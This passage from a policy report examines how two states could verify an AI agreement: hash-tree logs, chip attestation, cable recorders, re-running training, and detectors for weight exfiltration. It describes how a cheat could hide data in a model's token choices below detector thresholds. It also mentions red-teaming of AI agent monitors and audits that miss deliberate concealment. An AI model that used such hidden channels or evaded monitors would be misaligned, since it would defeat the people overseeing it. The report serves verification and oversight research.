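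| 2, testing before release | Fingerprints of the tested model, the test set and the released model, plus the settings, results and dates | Whether the test came first, and whether anyone changed the questions afterwards |
| 3, incident warnings | When the incident began, when staff noticed it, who judged how serious it was and why, and when the warning went out | Whether State A met the 24-hour deadline |

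Some of these entries make up for gaps in the drafting. Clause 3 doesn't say when the 24 hours begin, so the log should record both when the incident happened and when it was discovered. It should also record decisions not to warn anyone, because State B will ask about them. The checkpoint fingerprints make it harder to pass off one model's training as two smaller, unrelated runs, because they would show that the second run started from the first run's final checkpoint.

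The training log has to cover every job on a declared site, including customer traffic and idle time, so that it can support what Scher and Thiergart (2024) call compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The site keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier confirms the entries, and the site then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 12,000 chips has 105 million in a year. If State B accepts the records for 80 million, the remaining 25 million are about a third of what a 10²⁶ run needs, so State A cannot have hidden a full run there, though it could have hidden one of 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

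### Hashes, chains and trees

The fingerprints are hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and the same file always gives the same string. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the file, and in practice nobody can find two files with the same hash. So if State A sends the hash of a checkpoint in March and hands over the file in June, State B can hash the file and check whether it is the same one.

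A busy site would produce a great many separate hashes. A hash chain ties them together by computing each new link from the previous link and the new record:

link *n* = hash(link *n* − 1, hash of record *n*)

If State A alters record 3, link 3 changes, and so does every link after it. State B therefore needs to keep only the latest link. But to prove that one old record belongs to the chain, State A has to supply the hash of every later record as well. In a chain of a billion records, that could mean 34 gigabytes.

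A hash tree, or Merkle tree, solves this by combining the hashes in pairs, then the pairs in pairs, until a single hash, the root, covers everything. With eight records it looks like this:

```
                        root
                /                  \
           h1-4                      h5-8 *
          /     \                   /     \
     h1-2 *      h3-4           h5-6       h7-8
     /   \       /   \          /   \      /   \
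   h1     h2   h3     h4 *    h5     h6  h7     h8
```

Suppose State B holds the root, and State A wants to prove that record 3 is in the tree. State A sends the record and the three hashes with asterisks. State B hashes the record to get h3 and combines that with h4 to get h3-4. Combining the result with h1-2 gives h1-4, and combining that with h5-8 gives a root. If this root matches the one State B already holds, record 3 was in the tree and nobody has changed it. State B learns only these three hashes about the other seven records.

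Doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. For about a billion records (2³⁰), the proof is 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes.

If a developer hashes a short record such as "no incident today", State B can work out what it says by hashing a few thousand likely phrases until one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it. A bigger limitation is that hashing doesn't make a record true. If an engineer enters a training job as customer traffic, the tree will preserve the false entry.

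### Why both sides must hold the same root

Suppose the two states ask an international secretariat to keep the log, and someone bribes or hacks the secretariat. The secretariat then shows State A a tree in which record 3 is a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and State B a tree in which record 3 is a batch of customer traffic. The two trees have different roots, but each is internally consistent, so every proof that either state requests will pass. Neither state will notice until they compare roots. State A could do the same if it kept the log itself, showing one version to State B's inspectors and another to the outside team that tests its models.

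The remedy is for the log keeper to send both states the root, the date and the number of records at a fixed hour each day. Both states sign the same message and keep a copy. Without the date, State A could write the whole of March's log in June.

State B also has to know that State A only adds records to the log and never changes or removes old ones. Suppose the tree held four records on Monday, so its root was h1-4, and State A added four more on Tuesday. State A sends the new root together with h5-8. State B combines Monday's root with h5-8, and if the result matches the new root, Monday's four records are still there unchanged. The same kind of proof works for trees of any size, though it usually takes a few more hashes.

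State A and State B should now sign their roots with the US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic (2026) announced jointly with OpenAI on December 5 that researchers at the two companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but they said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards. One of those standards builds its signatures entirely from hashes, so this is some reassurance about the hashes too. Publishing each root would also make a forged signature less useful, because everyone could see which root was current on which day. A company called Surety began doing this in 1995 by printing a weekly hash in the classified pages of *The New York Times*.

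### The web's public logs

Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, already uses hash trees on a very large scale. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site's cryptographic key belongs to the bank. In 2011 intruders at one authority, the Dutch firm DigiNotar, issued themselves a certificate for Google, and someone used it to spy on Gmail users in Iran. Engineers at Google then proposed that authorities enter every certificate in logs that anyone can read.

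The second version of the standard, the RFC Editor's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, provides for signed roots, proofs that a record is in the tree, and proofs that a newer tree extends an older one. An authority submits a certificate, and the log returns a signed timestamp, in effect a promise to include the certificate. Banks and researchers run monitors, programs that copy the logs and look for certificates nobody should have issued. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft of the same standard, explains that anyone who has seen a timestamp can demand proof that the certificate is in the log. Failure to supply that proof is evidence that the log has misbehaved.

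Two governments can compare roots much more easily than web users can, because millions of browsers may each see a different root. In other ways, logging is harder for AI than for web certificates. Certificates are public, so monitors can read them, whereas State B would see only hashes. The major browsers also reject certificates without timestamps from the logs, so an authority has to use the logs if it wants those browsers to accept its certificates. But a chip runs a training job just as fast whether or not the job is logged, so State B also has to consider who or what writes the entries.

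### Software, chips or cables

The cheapest option is to let the developers' own software write the log. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw to bill customers and catch fraud, and Ansari rates these records as usable for monitoring today. The records do not cover data centres that developers run themselves, or show when a customer has split a run between two cloud companies. State A's own people also write each entry before anyone hashes it.

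Developers can make a false entry harder to sustain by recording more. Ansari describes a scheme called proof of learning, in which the developer regularly saves the model's state and records which data it used next. A verifier can then re-run part of the training and compare the results. Under another proposal, each chip's firmware would take the snapshots, hash them and send the hashes to a server the verifier trusts. Ansari thinks both schemes still need research.

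That second proposal moves the recording into the chip. An H100 starts up only with firmware that Nvidia has signed, and it can then use its built-in secret key to sign a report on its own state. This is called attestation, and a verifier anywhere in the world can check the signature. The H100 also has counters for the operations it performs. In principle, attestation and the counters could together give State B the signed count of operations that clause 1 needs.

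Several practical obstacles remain. In an April 2026 survey, Ansari considers the counters the weakest option against a determined cheat, because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari also reports that the protected mode that attestation relies on did not yet work across many chips at once, and frontier training uses thousands. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, an older technology of this kind. An owner who extracts a chip's key can forge anything the chip would sign, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips would withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

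A purpose-built meter would be better, and it could be small. One design in Ansari's survey adds 10,000 small circuits to a chip and takes up less than 1% of an H100. But Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough chips have the meter. If the two states started in January 2027, they would have to wait until between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and Thiergart see a quicker route in a separate secure processor that sits beside an existing chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years. But cryptography built into hardware is difficult to replace. If a signature scheme fails, the owner may have to replace the chips, which seems a more practical worry since December 5.

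Devices on the cables do not rely on the chip at all. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include checks inside the chip, and those four also include devices outside it. Outside devices might cover older chips that have no security features, although Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether such devices could cover every case.

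### A recorder on the cables

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) sets out a design for a device that sits on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes all the content that passes in either direction and sends the hashes to the verifier, while the prover keeps the data. The verifier can later pick any hash and demand the data behind it, which goes to a secure facility that checks it without showing it to the verifier's staff. The aim is to stop the prover from getting the results of undeclared work out of the building.

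Each side has reason to distrust a box that the other side built. State A would worry that State B's box leaked its secrets, while State B would worry that State A's box let some traffic through unrecorded. Nor could they easily agree on a neutral chip, since a survey that Cankaya and colleagues cite found no single technique that can vouch for one against a highly capable adversary. Their answer is to use processors that only one side has to trust, and to let the other side watch what comes out of them. An outgoing packet of data goes through these steps:

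1. A component called a warden overwrites the parts of the packet's header that a sender can choose freely. Otherwise someone could hide messages there. Choosing port 5000 or port 5001 for a connection conveys one bit, and at 1,000 connections a second that adds up to about 10 megabytes a day.
2. The warden fills some of those fields with random numbers that neither side controls. A device from each side commits to a number in advance, both reveal their numbers, and the warden uses a combination of the two.
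3. The warden holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them cannot carry a message either.
4. A processor that the verifier trusts hashes the contents and sends the hashes, and nothing else, along a separate optical fibre.
5. A passive splitter on that fibre divides the light and gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The prover can compute the same hashes and confirm that no secrets went with them.

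The prover also controls a device that evens out the timing of the hashes, in case the hash processor is used to send signals through it. The verifier has its own splitter after that device to check that the hashes were not altered. Both sides therefore rely on how glass splits light, which is easier to agree on than how a processor behaves.

Hashing every packet separately would expose some of the content. A packet may contain a single token (a word or part of a word), and a model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens. State B could hash every possible single-token packet and find the one that matches the recorded hash. Putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing packets in groups of a hundred, prevents this.

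Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with relatively little spent on parts. Storage would cost more. For a site with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, they estimate that State A would have to keep 1,260 petabytes of data for each year of traffic. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, under 1% of the cost of such a data centre. State B would have to store up to 200 petabytes of hashes, which would cost about €3.6 million at the same price per petabyte. These are upper limits, and better data handling could reduce them by several orders of magnitude.

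The plan depends on demanding assumptions. All traffic must pass through the device, so somebody has to guard the site against hidden radios and signals sent down the power lines. The prover must keep all the hashed data for as long as the agreement requires. The analysis concerns sites where AI answers customers' questions, and it does not cover ways to limit what someone could secretly send in.

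All this is still a design, though its parts exist and stock exchanges already use similar taps to timestamp trades. The team's simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while the site in their estimate would send around 320 gigabits a second. Faster hardware should close that gap, since other researchers have built wardens that run at 100 gigabits a second.

Cankaya and colleagues worry most about leaks through the model's answers. Often several words would suit the same spot in an answer, and a cheat can hide a message in which ones are used. They estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could get through even when the recorded work is carefully re-run. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes a model's output exactly repeatable is improving and could prevent most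 of this leakage.

The design has another weakness for clause 1, which covers large runs whether or not the results leave the site. A training site might take in its data at the start, exchange little with the outside for a month, and then send out one large file. The recorder would record that file but would not count the operations, and if State A used the new model only inside the building, there might be no file to record. State B would also need taps on the cables between the chips, which Cankaya and colleagues plan to describe separately.

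In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would need purpose-built recording hardware in the data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides have checked and can use to examine secret records.

### What the law requires now

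Governments already require some AI logging, or soon will, but for purposes other than convincing a rival. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants and those that serve as safety parts in certain products. For systems that identify people remotely, such as face recognition, the logs must at least include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.

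None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. One stated reason is that technical standards were late. Systems on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

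Even then, the logs will record how a system behaved in use, not how anyone trained it. The retention period would also be too short for clause 1, since a developer could delete the first records of a 290-day run before the run ended.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closer. Signatories document the compute and energy used for each model and keep the file for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the models that pose the greatest risks, they also keep descriptions of their evaluations and the results for ten years after a model goes on the market. For serious incidents, they record the dates, chain of events, model involved, response and root cause, and keep the record for at least five years.

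On paper, that touches all three clauses of the example agreement. But these documents are available on request to the AI Office, the EU's regulator, and not to a rival state. The documentation rules do not require a company to lodge a dated hash with anyone, so it could rewrite a file before handing it over. The code even lets a company wait until the AI Office asks before compiling information on the key decisions behind a risk assessment. Ansari also found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no technical means of confirming them.

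As the cheapest step, State A could pass a law requiring every developer above a certain size to log its jobs in a hash tree and send the government the root each day. The government could then pass the roots on to State B. Each developer would send only 32 bytes a day, so the cost would be trivial, and no secrets would leave the country. State B would then know that nobody had rewritten the records. But until someone fits recorders to the chips or cables, it would have only the developers' word that the entries were true when they wrote them.

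## Checking the audit trail against what happened

If the roots match, State B knows that nobody has altered State A's log. It still has to check whether the entries were true when they were made and whether any are missing. A developer could record a training job as customer traffic, which would make the log false, or leave the job out, which would make the log incomplete even if every entry in it were true.

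*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for auditing companies that train models on a client's behalf. The system first compares hashes to show that the stored data is intact, then repeats part of the computation to show that the company did the work honestly. Neither step would reveal a job that the company never recorded. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats ruling out undeclared work as a separate task from checking declared work.

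### How many entries to check

State B cannot check every job, so it picks some at random, as its inspectors do with serial numbers. If a fraction *p* of the entries is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

because each check misses with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* have to miss for the cheat to escape. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a log in which one entry in a thousand is false. There, 3,200 checks find a false entry 96% of the time. The length of the log hardly matters, and 3,200 checks work as well on a billion entries as on a million. The value of *p* matters a great deal. If one entry in 100,000 is false, State B needs about 300,000 checks to reach 95%. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes 3/*p* checks.

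But State A chooses *p*, and would make it very small, because a single false entry can hide an entire training run. If only one entry in a log of a million is false, 3,200 checks have about a 0.3% chance of finding it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proposes mathematical proofs for randomly chosen pieces of a model's computation, has the same problem on a smaller scale. In its largest example, the verifier samples 3 of 161 pieces, so it would have a 1.9% chance of finding a single false piece.

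State B can respond by drawing chip-hours instead of entries. It picks a random chip and a random hour, then checks the job logged for them. This makes large jobs more likely to come up. At the 12,000-chip site, a run of 10²⁶ operations uses 69 million of the year's 105 million chip-hours, or 66%, so three draws have a 96% chance of hitting it at least once (1 − 0.34³ ≈ 0.96). At a site with 100,000 chips, the same run uses only about 8% of the year's chip-hours, and State B needs 37 draws for a 95% chance. State A gains nothing by splitting the run into a thousand small false entries, because together they cover the same chip-hours.

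These figures assume that a check always detects a false entry. If it detects only half of them, State B needs roughly twice as many draws. The figures also assume that State A cannot predict the draws. The method in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) requires secret selection, because a cheat who knew which records the verifier would pick could cheat in the others. State B should therefore draw its sample only after State A has signed the root for the period.

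### Re-running part of a training run

When a draw lands on a training job, State B needs a way to test the entry. Most current proposals descend from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which works as follows:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware hashes the part of the model in that chip's memory and stores the hash.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which consists of the settings, the training data in the order the model saw it, and the checkpoints saved along the way.
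3. Inspectors read a hash off a chip, and the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to it.
4. The verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. It starts from the earlier one, repeats the training steps in between, and checks that the result is close to the later one.

Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier repeats only short segments. Inspectors would also need to check relatively few chips if the run was large. Shavit calculates that, for an owner with 100,000 chips, 60 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations within a month of its end. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take about 24,300 inspections a year.

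The weak point is that a cheat might invent a false training history that ends at the real checkpoint. Researchers have done this against proof of learning, the earlier scheme on which Shavit builds. A state would be even harder to guard against, because it knows the true history and might be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on the training. The crudest trick is to claim that the numbers in the chip's memory were the random values from which training starts. Shavit would prevent this by making developers generate the starting values from a public formula and a short seed.

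Shavit also suggests that developers lodge hashes of their settings and data before training begins. At that point nobody knows which checkpoint a chip will record, so nobody can prepare a false history to match it. But it isn't obvious how to do this for reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts become the training data. This matters more now that so much of the improvement in models comes from reinforcement learning. Shavit does not claim to have a provably secure protocol and leaves finding one to later work.

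Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, have since built a system that records every training step. It stores a compact fingerprint of the model before and after each update, along with hashes of the data, and repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random. They tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In their main tests, which split training across two chips, the system added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. It caught added, removed and swapped training data with near certainty whenever there was enough of it to corrupt a model. This fits the sampling formula, since a cheat who falsifies 300 updates escapes a 1% check about 5% of the time. However, the system has only a 1% chance of repeating a single falsified update.

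Liu and Sharma want to make research papers easier to trust, and their assumptions suit that purpose. The checking program runs on the trainer's own machines, and they assume the trainer cannot decipher or modify it. That may be a reasonable assumption about a graduate student submitting to a leaderboard, but State B could not make it about State A's intelligence services.

### Why an honest re-run can differ

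Step 4 of Shavit's procedure checks whether two results are close rather than identical, because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. As a result, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds back down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A model's output depends on billions of such sums, and their order varies with the type of chip, the software, and how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and gave 80 different answers.

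Karvonen and colleagues looked for a way to tell this noise from cheating when a verifier re-runs a model's answers. To generate each token, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, then the server adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier with the seed can reproduce them. If the verifier gets a different token from the prover, it measures how far the prover's token was below the highest total. Rounding is a good explanation for a small gap, but not for a wide one.

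They tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, collecting about a million tokens from each of nine set-ups per model. Five set-ups were honest but used different chips or software. The other four had faults such as a wrong seed or a model compressed to 4-bit numbers. Across the honest set-ups, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method detected the compressed model almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but needed between 1,000 and 5,000 to detect subtler changes.

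Compression matters for clause 1 because a compressed model needs fewer chips. State A could serve its customers with a compressed model, log the full-size one, and train something else on the chips it saved.

To set the tolerance, the verifier runs the declared model on hardware it trusts, measures how much the results vary, and puts the threshold just beyond that variation. *PoTS* (2025) uses a similar method for training steps, in which an auditor repeats the training under different random conditions and sets the limit from the spread of the results. The limit has to be looser when there is more variation among machines that run the model correctly. When Karvonen and colleagues combined results from two generations of Nvidia chips, their standard score could no longer detect the two smallest faults in the 30-billion-parameter model. The score did detect them when the prover and verifier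 used matching equipment, and combining the scores in a different way also helped.

For that model, one supposedly honest software package produced about as much noise as a real fault, and Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their baseline. State A and State B would have to negotiate decisions like that, and State A would have reason to insist on the noisiest equipment it could plausibly defend.

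### What the tolerance lets through

A looser tolerance gives State A more room to hide a message in its choice of tokens. If the verifier would accept any of *n* tokens at a given position, State A can send log₂ *n* bits by choosing among them, so a choice between two tokens carries one bit.

Rinberg and colleagues measured how much data a cheat could hide in the output of four models, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, re-running cut this to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum. That model's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so an unchecked token could carry about 17 bits, and 0.5% of 17 is a little under 0.1. Cankaya and colleagues base their estimate of 0.1 bits per token on this result. At that rate, a thief with a terabyte of daily traffic would need more than 200 days to steal a one-terabyte model, instead of one day. The Rinberg paper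 gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in its abstract and as 0.01% in its list of contributions, which is a large difference for anyone who has to investigate the alarms.

Later work suggests that false alarms are a serious problem. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, replayed honest answers from four models and found mismatches on 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens, but 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one. They also tested the thresholds from Rinberg and colleagues, raising an alarm at the first token in the most suspicious class. That rule raised an alarm on at least 98% of honest streams of 250 answers and never caught the simpler of the two leaks they tested. Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately not specified how to turn suspicious tokens into an alarm.

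Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues add up weak evidence over many answers instead. In simplified form, the verifier starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and *λ* controls how much each answer changes the score. If *q* is 0.1 and *λ* is 2, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8 and a clean one multiplies it by 0.8. For honest answers the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to rise. With the alarm set at 200, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the equipment stay as they were during calibration. If a leak makes half the answers suspicious, the score typically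 passes 200 after about 13 answers.

The monitor caught every stream from a leaker who did not know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 answers. A leaker who knows the seed can hide bits only where two tokens are almost tied, so the leak looks much more like rounding. The monitor still caught this kind of leak at 0.026 bits per token on one model, but on another it missed a leak of 0.030 bits per token throughout the 250-answer test. State A would know its own seeds, so State B would face this harder case. At 0.03 bits per token, the 200,000-chip site in the earlier estimate could leak a terabyte in about eight days.

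Cankaya and colleagues propose reducing the noise. If State A also logs the software version, the chips, the seeds and which requests the server handled together, identical hardware can often reproduce the output bit for bit, and the tolerance can shrink towards zero. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released software in April 2026 that makes one of its leading models repeatable in this way, apparently with little loss of speed.

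### A sealed place to re-run secret work

Re-running requires the model, the prompts and the training data, and State A will not hand those to State B. Shavit's solution is a small cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. Combined with the recorder on the cables, a check would go like this:

1. State B picks a hash that it already holds and asks for the data behind it.
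2. State A finds the data and brings it to the facility. If the hash covers 150 packets of one token each, this might mean a 120-token answer and the first 30 tokens of another.
3. The facility hashes the data. If the result differs from State B's hash, State A has failed the check.
4. The facility re-runs the work and compares the results, within the agreed tolerance.
5. It can then run agreed tests, such as adding up a training run's operations or scoring the finished model.
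6. Only the verdicts leave the building.

Even a yes-or-no verdict reveals some information. If State B could keep inventing new tests, it could work out a secret from the answers, so the states should agree on the list of tests beforehand.

Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Cankaya and colleagues mention two ways around this. The facility could use the same chips as State A without trusting them, with taps controlling everything that goes in or out. Or it could use other machines, running software that exactly imitates State A's chips.

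A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need for a facility. It is a mathematical proof that a computation was correct, and it reveals nothing else about the data. The obstacle has been the time it takes. According to figures that Karvonen and colleagues quote for a model with 13 billion parameters, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 131 seconds for a model of that size, and verification takes under half a second. It is faster because its proof covers only how a finished model performs on text that the auditor chooses, and not how the developer trained it. That could help State B confirm a test result under clause 2, but it would not count operations for clause 1.

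### What the checks cost

How long it takes to re-run a segment of training, from one checkpoint to the next, depends on how often the developer saves checkpoints. If State A trains on 10,000 chips and saves a checkpoint every hour, repeating one segment takes 10,000 chip-hours, or more than four days at a facility with 100 chips of the same kind. Saving every six minutes cuts that to ten hours but requires ten times as much storage. If a complete checkpoint takes up 5 terabytes, a 290-day run would produce 35 petabytes with hourly checkpoints and 350 with six-minute ones. At the price Cankaya and colleagues use, €500 for a 28-terabyte drive, the drives would cost about €0.6 million or €6.2 million, either of which is small compared with the price of 10,000 AI chips.

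A small facility may also need a looser tolerance, because spreading the work over 100 chips instead of 10,000 changes the order in which numbers are added.

Re-running answers to customers takes less computing, because the verifier already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once, which is three to five times as efficient as generating them one by one. Re-running 1% of a site's answers would therefore use 0.2% to 0.3% of the computing used to generate them all. The disks State A needs to store the traffic are the bigger expense. State B could store less by keeping one hash for a whole month of traffic instead of one per packet, but then every check would require re-running a month of work.

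Shavit expects all these overheads to grow in line with the prover's computing, and thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

### Work that never reached the log

All of these checks start from an entry in the log. To show that the log for a declared site is complete, State A relies on the compute accounting described earlier, in which the verified jobs leave too few chip-hours for a violation. State A can cheat by overstating the chip-hours a job used. It might log a job at 10 million chip-hours when the job needed 7 million, and train in secret with the other 3 million. A re-run would still reproduce the job's output, so the facility would also have to time the work on the same type of chip. Baker and colleagues list how to estimate the efficiency a given job should achieve as an open research problem.

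Meters offer evidence independent of the audit trail. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the pattern of the permitted work, which was answering prompts and idling, and flagged anything that looked different. It did this without needing examples of what training looks like. When Kimpson inserted 188 short bursts of training between answers, the program caught all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

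One alarm is weak evidence for a rate, but if that rate held, a site with 12,000 chips would produce about 33,000 false alarms a day, so State B would have to look for alarms on many chips at once. The experiment also used a tiny model, with 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to beat the detector.

State A could sabotage the recording of permitted work by secretly running some training during it. Inspectors would find this harder to notice than forgetting to record one kind of permitted work, which makes the alarm sound almost constantly whenever that work runs. In Kimpson's test, adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold completely hid one form of disguised training. The monitor still caught undisguised training, so a trial run with a known training job would not have exposed the problem. State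 B could protect itself by re-running the jobs that State A logged during the recording and checking that they account for all of it.

A power meter cannot replace re-running logged work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a power reading cannot confirm that the declared work took place, and that the operator controls clock speeds, number formats and idle time, all of which affect the reading. State B needs re-running to show that the logged work was real, and meters to show how much computing capacity was left for other work.

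Inspectors can't sample logs or read meters at a site that hasn't been declared. Shavit adds that a great many chips already sold lack the necessary security features and may be impossible to trace. Because of these sites and chips, nobody could reliably detect a training run below a certain size.

### Determined states and forbidden purposes

Nobody has tried these checks against a determined state. Cankaya and colleagues want security specialists to attack their recorder, which is still a design. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the methods based on chips and external devices until research advances substantially. Scher and Thiergart think most verification methods need years of development.

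Scher and Thiergart reply that greater access can often make up for missing technology, so two governments that badly wanted an agreement could begin with more intrusive inspections. Baker and colleagues propose several largely independent methods, so that a cheat who defeats the recorder could still be caught by the meters or the staff. Shavit relies on uncertainty, since State A has to commit to a transcript before it knows which tests State B will run, and State B can keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does.

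Even if every device worked, the audit trail would not show why a model was trained. Suppose State A truthfully logs that it trained a model on published virology papers for vaccine research. The re-run matches and the chip-hours add up, but the log would look exactly the same if the army had ordered the model to help design a weapon. Shavit accepts that harmful and beneficial training use the same hardware and differ, at most, in their code and data. The proposed answer is to write rules about what a transcript can show, such as the amount of computing, the type of data or the share of reinforcement learning, and to test what the finished model can do.

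## Commissioning an independent evaluation

Clause 2 of the example agreement forbids releasing a frontier model until an outside team has tested it for cyber-attack and biological-weapon capability. It does not specify who chooses the team or what the team may see, so State A could comply by paying a friendly consultancy to question the model for an afternoon. Before any testing starts, the two states have to agree who will do it, what access the testers will have, which risks they will test for, how long they will have, who pays, and who may publish the result.

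### Terms to settle before the test

A government institute is the natural choice for some weapons tests, because the correct answers are classified. But State B may doubt that State A's institute would fail State A's leading company. A private auditor could work for both governments, though it would probably hope for more business from the developers it tests. State B would trust its own testers most, but they would be State A's least preferred option, since any weakness they found could end up with State B's hackers. Both states might tolerate a mixed team, with a few specialists from each state's institute and a private firm that both have approved.

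Even with a mixed team, State B won't show its test questions to State A, whose developers could train on them, and State A won't hand over the model. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip whose contents outsiders cannot read, could in principle hold both the questions and the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, though only on small systems outside commercial use.

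The next choice is how much access to give the testers. With black-box access, they send prompts and read the answers. With white-box access, they can also examine and alter the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probability the model gave to each word. At every level of access, the testers need a version with the safety filters switched off. A filter that blocks every question about pathogens would keep them from finding out what the model can do, and someone who stole the model could run it without the filter.

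Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. Clause 2 covers only two forms of misuse, so a model that routinely deceived its users could pass.

Automated tests can run in parallel and finish in days, so a deadline mostly limits the work people do, such as recruiting volunteers for a comparison group or looking for cleverer ways to use the model. Good access can partly make up for limited time. In October 2026, METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that two outside researchers with three weeks of deep access found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents.

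The developer usually pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they select, and proposes an independent body to handle accreditation and funding. State A and State B could do something similar by paying into a joint fund that no developer controls.

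Developers can also influence whether an assessment that uses confidential information is published. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors but not shape the conclusions. The public would get a redacted summary, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report. In the example agreement, it makes sense for the testers to send their verdict to both governments at the same time. They can withhold any details that would help an attacker.

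### Four levels of assurance

An audit can be honest and still support very little. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell a reader how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can catch | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of one system, plus company statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Abilities that take sophisticated effort to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
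| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access, samples of training logs, compute records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
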